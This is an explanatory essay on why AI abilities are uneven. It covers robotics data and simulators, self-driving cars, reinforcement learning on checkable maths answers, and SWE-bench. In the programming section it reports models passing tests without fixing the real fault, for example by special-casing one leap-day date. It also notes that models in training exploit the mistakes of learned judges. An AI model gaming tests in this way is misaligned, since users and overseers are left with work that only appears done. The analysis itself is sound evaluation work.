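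Scarce data therefore looks like the better explanation for RNA, while for gene activity the evidence does not yet favour either explanation. Researchers could test the RNA case by training a protein system on only as many structures and related sequences as are available for RNA. If it did about as badly as the RNA systems, scarce data would be enough to explain the gap. If it did much better, RNA must be harder to learn. For gene activity, researchers could repeat the same experiments and see how well one set of results predicts the other, to estimate the lowest error a model could reach. They could then train the models on increasing numbers of altered genes. If the error kept falling towards that limit, more data would probably solve the problem. If it levelled off well above the limit, the models would need data on something these experiments don't measure.

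## Robots and self-driving cars: imperfect simulators, scarce data and rare events

Protein researchers could train their systems on fifty years of archived measurements, but nobody kept a similar archive of how people move their hands when they tie a bin bag or wash a pan. Many roboticists think this lack of data is the main reason robots lag so far behind programs that work with text. An older explanation is based on evolution.

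### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but that it was hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from the robotics AI company Physical Intelligence, gives the newer example of language models that can solve Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but can't write down the answer with a pencil.

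Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has made their brains extremely good at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it feels difficult because people are still bad at it.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, an essay for Epoch AI, works out what evolution could have contributed. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. Storing the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes, while the human genome holds less than a gigabyte. Genes therefore can't contain finished skills, and evolution must have improved the way the brain learns. Each connection fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and a person lives for about a billion seconds before the age of 30, so the brain's training by then takes roughly

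(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second) × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations

The largest AI models already use more than that, and far more data. Erdil reasons that if people are still better at some tasks, the brain must have better learning algorithms for them, most likely for evolutionarily old skills that mattered for survival. AI can compensate with more data where data exist. He therefore expects AI to succeed early at tasks that are new in evolutionary terms and well documented, such as language.

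AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the pattern on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers rarely discuss the many tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, or the many that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. If they mostly discuss tasks that are hard for only one of the two, they will see an inverse relationship between human and computer difficulty whether or not there is one among tasks in general. The essay also points out that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning made rapid progress on it around 2012.

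Walking offers a rough test of the evolutionary account. Animals walked long before any of them used tools, so if the age of a skill mattered most, walking should be harder for robots than handling objects, but it is easier. Erdil's version of the account can accommodate this because it also considers data and the strength of natural selection. Still, the age of a skill evidently isn't enough to explain the difference, and simulators explain it better.

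### What a simulator gets wrong

A physics simulator calculates the forces on each object, works out where everything will be a fraction of a second later, and repeats. It models a robot's own body well, because engineers know the weight of the legs and the strength of the motors, but it is much less accurate when the robot touches other things.

Take a robot that holds a glass between two fingers. Each finger presses with force N, and friction stops the glass from slipping as long as

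2μN ≥ mg

where mg is the weight of the glass and μ measures how well the fingers grip. A 300-gram glass weighs about 3 newtons. If the simulator sets μ at 0.5, pressing with 3 newtons is enough, and a robot might learn to press with 4 to be safe. If the real glass is slightly wet and μ is 0.3, it needs 5 newtons and the robot drops it.

Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, explains why such errors are hard to remove. Friction depends on microscopic differences between surfaces, objects bend slightly under pressure, and the points of contact keep changing. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Soft objects are even harder to simulate because they can change shape in many ways. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a glass, but a simulator that represents a shirt as 5,000 connected points needs 15,000 numbers.

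Walking tolerates more error than handling objects does. If a foot lands a centimetre from where it should, the next step can correct for it. Rivière and Denain (2026) note in *Where Autonomy Works* that a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, says that simulated practice works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects.

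Researchers can reduce the gap between simulation and reality by randomising the simulator. They train the robot in thousands of simulated worlds with different friction, weights and motor delays. If the friction coefficient μ varies between 0.3 and 0.7, the robot learns to press with at least 5 newtons, which works for every glass in that range. In 2019 OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, with about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The real hand solved 60% of moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the hardest ones.

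The method has a drawback, since a grip firm enough for a wet glass may crush a paper cup. It also helps only with things the simulator represents, so changing the friction of a simulated shirt doesn't help much if the simulator gets the folds wrong.

### How far handling lags behind walking

In a February 2026 survey of robotics for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain found that results varied a great deal from task to task. Companies were already using robots to deliver food, carry goods around warehouses and inspect underwater pipes. A humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree had walked through snow at −47°C for several hours. But most tasks that involve handling objects were still confined to laboratories, except for simple ones in controlled places.

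| Task | Reported success | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Over 99% | Close to human |
| Folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% | About 60% of human speed |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | About a fifth of human speed for simple items |
| Threading shoelaces through eyelets | 83% | About a fifth |
| Folding harder clothes such as jeans | 75% | A tenth or less |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Fragments only; a person turned the screws | Not measured |

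Companies measured these rates in different ways, so small differences mean little. But robots clearly do best where the objects are simple or someone has arranged the workplace to suit the robot. Warehouse picking involves thousands of kinds of object, but the shelves, lighting and basic movement stay the same.

More recent results show that a detail of the task can greatly affect a robot's success rate, even when a person would hardly notice a difference in difficulty. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports DeepMind's results for a model released in July 2026. With one type of hand, the robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, probably because the thread has to line up first. It succeeded in 44% of attempts to tie a bin bag and 32% of attempts to use a dustpan.

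### A hundred thousand years of data

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. Someone reading 240 words a minute without stopping would read about 12.6 trillion words in that time. A robot needs recordings that pair video with the exact movements of its motors, and the largest such dataset he knew of in 2025 held about one year's worth.

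He adds, with some irony, that at this rate general-purpose robots will arrive in 100,000 years. The rate will not stay the same. If companies collected one year of data in the first year and doubled the amount they collected each year, their total would pass 100,000 years of data in the seventeenth year. With tenfold annual growth, it would pass that mark in the sixth. No one knows whether a robot needs as much data as a language model does.

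The variety of the data matters at least as much as the amount. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, has collected 22 years of data from machines that have sorted more than 100 million packages. The data has helped the company build machines that stack packages, but it includes nothing about laundry. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* describes a smaller but more varied shared dataset, Open X-Embodiment, with about 2,000 hours (twelve weeks) of data from many types of robot at 21 institutions. After training on it, a robot picked up a Coke can, although the data collected on that robot included none.

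Computing power doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the largest models for handling objects were trained with about 1% as much computing power as the largest AI models of other kinds. Many of the companies that built them also build those larger models, so they could presumably have used more computing power if they'd had enough data to make it worthwhile. The robots' hardware may also limit progress.

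### Ways around the shortage

The most direct remedy for scarce robot data is remote operation, in which a person steers the robot through a task, often hundreds of times, while a computer records every movement. The data are exact but slow to collect, since an hour of data takes at least an hour of someone's work.

Video is far more plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, including many videos of people cooking and folding clothes. But two-dimensional video doesn't show exactly where each finger is or how hard it presses, and programs that try to reconstruct the movements make errors about as large as the ones that spoil simulations.

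A third approach starts with a model pretrained on text and images, then trains it on robot data. Such a model doesn't have to learn from robot demonstrations what a mug is or that dirty plates belong in the sink. Rivière and Denain report that every leading company working on the hardest tasks now starts from a pretrained model of some kind. The best direct comparison they cite comes from the Toyota Research Institute, which ran 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. In nearly every case, a pretrained model did at least as well as models trained on a single task.

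These methods have worked better than some experts expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had thought a robot would need a sense of touch to insert a key, but Physical Intelligence did it with cameras and more demonstrations. According to Rivière and Denain, the company needed less than nine hours of new data for most of the challenges, though its average success rate was only about 52%.

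It is less clear how well the skills carry over to new places. Another Physical Intelligence model learned from about 104 homes and then tidied unfamiliar ones almost as well as a model that had trained in them. That is the strongest evidence in the survey that robots can generalise. Most of the other demonstrations didn't test generalisation. DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) still describes moving a skill from one robot body to another as "incredibly difficult", despite the Coke can example.

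### Two results from late 2026

In November 2026 DeepMind released a successor model. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced that a humanoid running it had achieved 96% success on Mercedes-Benz production lines. According to 宋子乔 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, the robot worked at plants in Hungary and Germany, taking metal brackets from bins of loose parts and putting them into a container in the order the line needed. One model tracked the job while another moved the arms and hands. The robot's maker, Apptronik, said a few weeks of extra training had improved performance a lot and that little of it was lost in the move to the real line.

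That last point is encouraging, because robots often do much worse outside the laboratory. But DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or how fast the line was moving. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to nearly 100%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would be about 95% to 97%. If one success means one bracket, a container of ten would be entirely right only about two-thirds of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). Warehouse robots already exceed 99%. The brackets are also rigid and much alike, so the task avoids the problems with soft and unfamiliar objects.

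The humanoid test by Artificial Analysis, in which GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It is more informative about flexibility because it included ten tasks and allowed few practice runs. But it took place in a simulator, where nothing breaks and the programmers choose the friction. The average also hides large differences between tasks. If the attempts were divided equally among the tasks, the model succeeded in all 20 attempts with the toy piano and the abacus, but in only about half of the other 80.

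How the model controls the robot can matter as much as which model it is. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a separate controller that has already learned how to move. Delay is another difficulty on real machines. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, notes that language models are slow to produce each new command, which matters more for catching a falling cup than for choosing which cupboard to open.

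### Driving and the long tail

Self-driving cars avoid most of the problems with contact because they are designed not to touch other objects. Engineers can simulate a car's movements accurately, and human drivers produce enormous amounts of data every day. The difficulty is the rare events that researchers call the long tail, such as a mattress on the motorway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Each kind is very unusual, but there are so many kinds that a car meets one fairly often.

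Some made-up numbers show why it slows progress. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare event and each happens once every 10 million miles. A car then meets one every 1,000 miles on average. Suppose also that the company's software handles an event perfectly once any of its cars has met that kind before. After a fleet has driven M million miles, the expected share of kinds it has never met is

e^(−M/10)

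| Miles driven by the fleet | Kinds never met | Average distance between unfamiliar events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,000 miles |
| 1 million | 90% | 1,100 miles |
| 10 million | 37% | 2,700 miles |
| 50 million | 0.7% | 148,000 miles |

The cars learn to handle everything ordinary in the first million miles, but they still meet unfamiliar events almost as often as before. Real roads are worse than this, because some events happen only once in a billion miles.

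Early forecasters saw that cars could already handle ordinary traffic and assumed they would soon handle the rest. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Google's project, which became Waymo, began testing on public roads in 2009 but did not open a service without safety drivers to the general public until October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area.

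In their 2025 conversation, Cotra and Narayanan used driving as an example of how the outside world can limit the speed of AI development. A company has to wait for its cars to encounter failures, and people may not want to help find them.

Waymo's driverless cars nevertheless had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, according to the company's analysis of 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. That figure is based on only a few serious crashes, but the reductions in less serious injuries were also large. AI as Normal Technology, a paper generally sceptical of bold claims about AI, also says that self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers.

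Deaths are harder to judge because they are rare. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Even with no deaths, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the human average. By September 2025, Waymo had driven about 127 million.

The safety figures also apply only to the places where Waymo operates. In 2025 these were parts of several American cities, which the company had mapped in detail. The maps show where the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights are, so a car doesn't have to work everything out from its sensors. When a car meets something unfamiliar, it can also get guidance from a person remotely. Goldberg has heard that Waymo combines learned models with traditional engineering, in which each part follows rules that people can test separately. He believes this is how robots will become reliable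 enough to go to work and collect more data. He has a commercial interest in that view, because Ambi takes the same approach, but Waymo's record supports it.

Waymo's experience suggests that a company can run a safe self-driving service without a broad world model if it has detailed maps, millions of miles of driving experience and remote staff who can help. The cars do need to predict what cyclists and other drivers will do in the next few seconds, but that is a small part of what a person knows about the world. Much of the broader knowledge seems to come from the remote staff. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road, while human drivers mostly managed to get through without help. The cars had instructions to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from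 the staff, and too many requests came in at once.

A broad world model might still make expansion cheaper by reducing the need for maps and remote help. Researchers could check whether the cars are acquiring such a model by measuring how often they request help per thousand miles and how much worse they drive in a city that hasn't been mapped for them.

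## Mathematics: training on answers a computer can check

A language model can attempt the same mathematics problem thousands of times, and a program can check each final answer at almost no cost. Companies have used this to train models by trial and error on a huge scale, first in mathematics and programming and then in office work. A self-driving car, by contrast, may travel thousands of miles before it meets an unfamiliar event.

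### Learning from a group of attempts

The model first writes several answers to one problem, with some randomness in its choice of words so that the answers differ. A program scores each answer, for example 1 if the final number is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a simple rule for how hard to push each attempt up or down:

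A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, so

each success: A = (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

each failure: A = (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The two large pushes up balance the six small pushes down. If only one attempt had succeeded, its A would have been about +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate also depends on which version of the standard deviation is used. With two successes, dividing by seven instead of eight gives +1.62 for each success and −0.54 for each failure.

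The same A applies to every word of an attempt, so when bad reasoning reaches a right answer, training reinforces the bad reasoning too. AlphaGo's training had a similar flaw, and in both cases the errors mostly averaged out.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek applied this method to a model that had only learned to predict text, without giving it any worked examples of reasoning. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, with more checking and more changes of approach.

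DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to judge the reasoning, because models in training learn to exploit the mistakes of such judges. It later used neural networks to judge qualities such as helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

### Problems at the edge of ability

If all eight attempts fail, every score is 0 and so is the mean. The top of the formula is then 0 for every attempt, and so is the standard deviation. Programmers add a small constant to the bottom to avoid dividing by zero, so every A is exactly 0. The model learns nothing from the computing power used on those attempts. The same happens if all eight succeed, because every score again equals the mean.

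If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that eight attempts all have the same result is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) also works out how many attempts it takes on average to see at least one success and one failure:

1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups of eight that teach nothing | Average attempts to see both results |
|---|---|---|
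| 0.1% | 99% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 92% | 100 |
| 10% | 43% | 10 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 3 |
| 90% | 43% | 10 |
| 99% | 92% | 100 |

Training is therefore most efficient on problems that the model sometimes solves. *DAPO* (2025) describes a common remedy of discarding problems that the model always or never gets right and sampling others until the batch is full. This keeps every update useful, but it doesn't help the model with the problems it never solves. Random play in Montezuma's Revenge had a similar limitation, since it rarely found the first key.

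Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this with small models whose entire training they controlled. The models first learned from arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. They were then trained with reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they could already solve occasionally. This increased the share of harder problems they could solve at least once in 128 tries. On the familiar problems, reinforcement learning made the models more likely to succeed on the first try but did not increase the share they could solve within 128 tries.

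In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of pretraining data that used a particular kind of story. Skills carried over to that kind of story if it made up at least 1% of the data, but not if it made up 0.1% or none. The models had only 100 million parameters, so the threshold may differ in larger ones. But the result suggests that a verifier can't make up for having no relevant data.

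Developers can also help models learn from problems that are too hard for them. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites these problems as simpler variants and raises the difficulty as the model improves. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends partial credit wherever possible, because an all-or-nothing score gives a failing model no signal about how to improve.

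### From final answers to proofs

An answer key is little help in grading proofs, and people read proofs far too slowly to grade millions of them. A proof checker such as Lean can grade proofs written in a formal language. The user enters commands called tactics, each of which makes one step, and Lean shows what is left to prove. Its core program then verifies the whole proof.

To prove that for every whole number n there is a larger prime, a first tactic might be to let p be the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. The next step is to show that p is larger than n. If p were not larger than n, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, and so also their difference, 1, which is impossible.

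*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proving a theorem like playing a board game. A tactic is a move, and the current facts and goals are the position. As in AlphaZero, a network suggests moves and estimates how much work is left, and its estimates guide a tree search. The program loses one point for each tactic, which encourages short proofs. If a proof splits into parts that need five and nine tactics, the program counts only the nine.

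AlphaProof needed a vast supply of problems because mathematics has no equivalent of Go's empty board, from which self-play can reach every position. It first learned from text and code, and from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. A language model then translated about 1 million ordinary problems into about 80 million formal ones. Many translations may have been inaccurate, but this did little harm because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement and could learn from either result. The main training took the equivalent of 4,000 specialised chips running for 20 days.

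When AlphaProof still couldn't solve a problem, it generated simpler or more general variants and trained on those. This let it solve a further 15% of a set of past olympiad problems, on top of those it had solved with 12 chip-hours of search each. The training used far more compute than the search, up to hundreds of chip-days per problem.

### From school contests to open problems

| Date | Test | Result |
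|---|---|---|
| 2021 | MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems | About 7% for the best model |
| 2022 | MATH | About 50% |
| July 2024 | International Mathematical Olympiad | Silver-medal score for two DeepMind programs |
| January 2025 | AIME 2024 | 77.9% for DeepSeek's model |
| July 2025 | International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal scores for DeepMind and OpenAI |
| Autumn 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level problems | 98% for GPT-6 Astra |

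The olympiad sets six problems for the world's best school students. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, and another DeepMind program solved the geometry problem. This took days of computing, while the students had nine hours.

A year later, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced a gold-medal score for DeepMind's language model. In a blog post of the same name, Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI's model had also scored 35 out of 42, and that both models had solved the first five problems and missed the sixth. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so Lean was evidently not essential for gold. Harmonic's system, Aristotle, reached the same level with Lean proofs.

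Contamination is possible for AIME 2024, because the problems were online before DeepSeek trained its model. It is much less of a concern for the olympiad, which sets new problems every year. A company can still prepare a model for the olympiad's style, since decades of past papers are available. Open problems are a stricter test, because nobody knows the answers.

One example is number 728 in an online collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It concerns how far a + b can exceed n when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. With n = 6, a = 3 and b = 4, for instance, 144 divides 720, and a + b exceeds n by 1. Erdős asked whether the excess could grow at least as fast as the logarithm of n across infinitely many cases in which a and b are both at least a fixed fraction of n.

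In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle showed that it can. Their proof sets n = 2m, a = m and b = m + k, which reduces the question to one about the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. The number of times a prime p divides this number equals the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. For m = 3 in base 2, 11 + 11 = 110 takes two carries, so 20, the number of ways to choose 3 things from 6, is divisible by 2² but not by 2³. The proof shows that there is always an m with enough carries for every relevant prime at once.

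Aristotle wrote the final proof in Lean. A person ran the two systems and gave feedback on a first attempt. The proof's strategy resembles earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance. The result was new, but it didn't require inventing a new branch of mathematics.

Another example, in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), concerns rings, which are systems where one can add, subtract and multiply, as with whole numbers. In 2014, Dan Anderson asked whether certain rings that satisfy one condition must also satisfy a stronger one. One program searched published theorems and wrote an argument in ordinary mathematical language that the answer is no. A second program translated the argument into Lean and filled in the details, with almost no human help.

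Contamination can't explain such results, because the training data couldn't contain a proof that nobody had written. Tuning to a test can't explain them either. Picking the best of many versions can make a lucky system look good, but whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how many versions were tried or how many attempts failed.

However, this depends on the problem really being open. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions in the literature. People also have to check that the Lean statement matches the original question. Because researchers can try hundreds of problems and announce only the ones they solve, a list of solved problems doesn't show the success rate. GPT-6 Astra has since helped to solve long-standing open problems, so the successes are no longer limited to obscure questions.

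### The verifier's law

In the 2025 essay *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed as a general rule that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions, which the table applies to a contest problem with an answer key and to inventing a healthy diet, his example of a task that is hard to check.

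| Condition | Contest problem | New diet |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Partly |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | No, it takes years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Only with many volunteers |
| The result of the check closely tracks quality | Mostly, though bad reasoning can give a right answer | No, because people's health varies for many other reasons |
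| Solutions can be ranked from better to worse | No, but one can average over many problems | Yes, for example by blood pressure |

People can make a task easier to check by preparing something beforehand, such as an answer key or a set of tests. Wei's best example of the law is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and improves on those that score well. One problem it worked on, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller ones, meets all five conditions. Wei expected AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

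The history of benchmarks supports the law less than it seems to. Wei points out that nearly all popular benchmarks of the previous ten years met the first four conditions, and that benchmarks that didn't meet them would have struggled to become popular. If researchers mostly measure tasks that are easy to check, their results can't show how quickly AI improves at other tasks. The law also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", which makes it hard to refute, since its defenders can always say that an unsolved task was not yet solvable.

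Nor is a verifier enough, as the simulated laundry task showed. Before a check can teach a model anything, some attempts have to succeed.

### What laboratories choose to train on

In *Verifiability*, also from 2025, Karpathy similarly argues that a model can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic reward for each. He expected AI to improve rapidly at such tasks and to lag at those that need creativity, strategy or common sense.

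By April 2026 Karpathy thought this was incomplete. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he attributed jaggedness to both what can be verified and what the laboratories care about. He was puzzled that a model could rework 100,000 lines of code, yet advise him to walk to a car wash 50 metres away when he wanted to wash his car.

Karpathy also gave the example of chess, at which GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5. Citing information he had seen online, he said someone at OpenAI had added a huge amount of chess data to the pretraining set, though many people saw the gain as part of a general improvement. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) confirms that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, all by players rated 1800 or higher. It doesn't report how the games affected GPT-4's play, so the claim that they improved it rests on Karpathy's account.

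Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, offers a rough formula, in a text that an AI model wrote from his talk and posts and that he read before publishing:

spike in ability ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

The formula is useful as a list of things to check, but its factors influence one another. Companies give more attention to valuable tasks, and then collect more data on them. The chess example shows that data can matter a lot even without reinforcement learning, so a jump on one benchmark may come from a decision about training data rather than a general advance, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

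### Practice environments for office work

Most office work lacks the answer keys and proof checkers available in mathematics, so AI companies build or buy practice environments, which are copies of software with tasks and automatic checks. An environment for online shopping might contain a fake shop, an instruction to order two blue mugs, and a program that inspects the shop's database afterwards. The environment then resets the shop for the next attempt. The check has to cover everything that matters. If it only tests whether the order includes two mugs, a model that also buys an unwanted teapot can still get full marks.

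In his letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes this work as laborious and piecemeal. Developers may build many environments just to teach a model to use a web browser, while a person needs far less practice and can apply what they learn more widely. Ng still expects such improvements to add up to rapid progress.

They seem to have done so already. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article in the analysts' newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built its flagship models for 18 months on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and all the gains came from later training. Redwood Research (2025) likewise suspects that better environments caused a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. It therefore doubts that further improvements to environments will make progress much faster than the existing trend, which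 already includes such improvements.

### Does this training show a lack of general learning?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, thinks the spending on training environments reveals a weakness in the models, since people don't have to rehearse every program they might use. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is little point in teaching them Excel beforehand, and if they won't, AI that can do most human work isn't close.

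Patel gives the example of a biologist who had to decide whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel replies that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that a job includes hundreds of such small tasks, which change from day to day, so nobody can build a training programme for each one.

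One objection is that teaching a skill once, during training, is cheaper than teaching it separately for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on knowledge of a particular company. Another objection is that companies need only automate AI research, and the automated researchers can then solve the learning problem. Patel finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn could do this, and asks why companies would bother to teach models to make PowerPoint slides if this plan would work.

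The best reply comes from a comment on the essay. Practice in enough different environments might produce a general ability to handle new situations, just as predicting enough text produced broad knowledge. A model trained this way could learn a new job by keeping notes, without further training. Even if it couldn't, thousands of copies could collect experience, build new environments and train their successors. They might need a thousand times as much data as a person and still learn a job sooner. The commenter concedes that this wouldn't work for tasks that nobody can attempt a thousand times, such as winning a war.

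This reply exposes a gap in Patel's argument. Companies might buy environments because models can't learn on the job, or because models gain that ability through practice. Rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions, give the reply some support. But those games are short and their rules don't change, whereas Patel is concerned with months of work at one company.

A fairer test would be to train a model on a growing number of office programs and measure how much practice it needs with each new one. If the amount fell steadily, environments would be teaching a general skill. If each new program took about as much practice as the last, Patel would be right about what the companies are paying for.

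## Programming: passing tests and doing the job

To teach a model office work, an AI company has to build things like a fake shop and a program that checks the orders. Software projects already come with much of what is needed for training. The code runs on any suitable computer, and most large projects include hundreds or thousands of automatic tests that their developers wrote to catch mistakes.

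Programming suits current methods in other ways too. Public projects keep a record of every change, often with a description of the fault it fixed, so a model can learn from a vast number of examples before it starts learning by trial and error. When an attempt fails, an error message often gives the line where the program stopped. A computer can then restore the project to its earlier state in seconds and try again. The programmer Simon Willison notes in *Code research projects with async coding agents like Claude Code and Codex* (2025) that writing and running some code can often answer a question about code definitively.

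But tests are a weaker verifier than Lean, because they check only the cases someone thought to include. A change also has to fit the rest of the project so that other people can understand and maintain it, and few tests check for that.

### How SWE-bench scores a repair

SWE-bench, a benchmark that researchers at Princeton and elsewhere introduced in 2023, takes its tasks from real faults and requests in twelve open-source Python projects. Suppose a function that adds a year to a date crashes on 29 February. The model receives the code from before the repair and the description of the fault, and it writes a change to the code. As Epoch AI explains, a program then applies the change and runs two sets of tests:

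- Fail-to-Pass tests failed before the project's own developers repaired the fault and passed afterwards. Here they check that the crash is gone.
- Pass-to-Pass tests passed both before and after. Here they check that ordinary dates still work.

The model succeeds only if every test in both sets passes. But if 29 February 2024 is the only leap day in the tests, the model could pass by writing a special rule for that date.

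Scores on SWE-bench rose quickly. In 2023 Claude 2 solved about 2% of the original tasks. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks that programmers had screened for clarity, and GPT-4o solved 33% of them. By late 2025 the best models solved about 80%. The 2% figure isn't strictly comparable with the later ones, because the screened tasks were easier and the software around the models had improved.

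By then scores on the benchmark had little room to rise. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the screened tasks were wrong, ambiguous or impossible. A model that solved every sound task would therefore score about 90% to 95%. Scores above that would be a warning sign, since a model can pass an impossible task only by luck or by having seen the answer.

Models may well have been trained on many of the answers. The faults and their repairs are all public, so a model trained on a later copy of a project probably had the repaired code in its training data. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) reports OpenAI's February 2026 argument that contamination and badly designed tests had limited the benchmark's value for measuring the best models.

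Contamination can also be indirect. METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It warned that useful ideas could have reached the models from published research as well as from public code, so removing exact answers from the training data wouldn't solve the problem. Reusing published ideas is a real skill, and human programmers do it too, but a score that depends on it is weaker evidence of how a model would do on problems nobody has written about.

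### What the maintainers rejected

In March 2026 METR published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it into "main" makes it part of the official version. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four experienced maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to accept, reviewed 296 AI-written contributions to three projects in the SWE-bench benchmark (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests.

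Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR needed to know how often they would reject a good repair. According to a summary on daily.dev, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR used human-written repairs as a baseline. For example, if maintainers accepted 70% of the human repairs and 35% of the AI ones, the adjusted acceptance rate for the AI repairs would be 50%, since they did half as well as the human ones. METR's finding that about half would fail already includes such an adjustment.

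The maintainers complained about code quality, but The Decoder reports that many rejections were for functional errors, where the agent had not fixed the underlying problem. This is more serious than a dispute about style, because the tests were supposed to catch such errors and did not.

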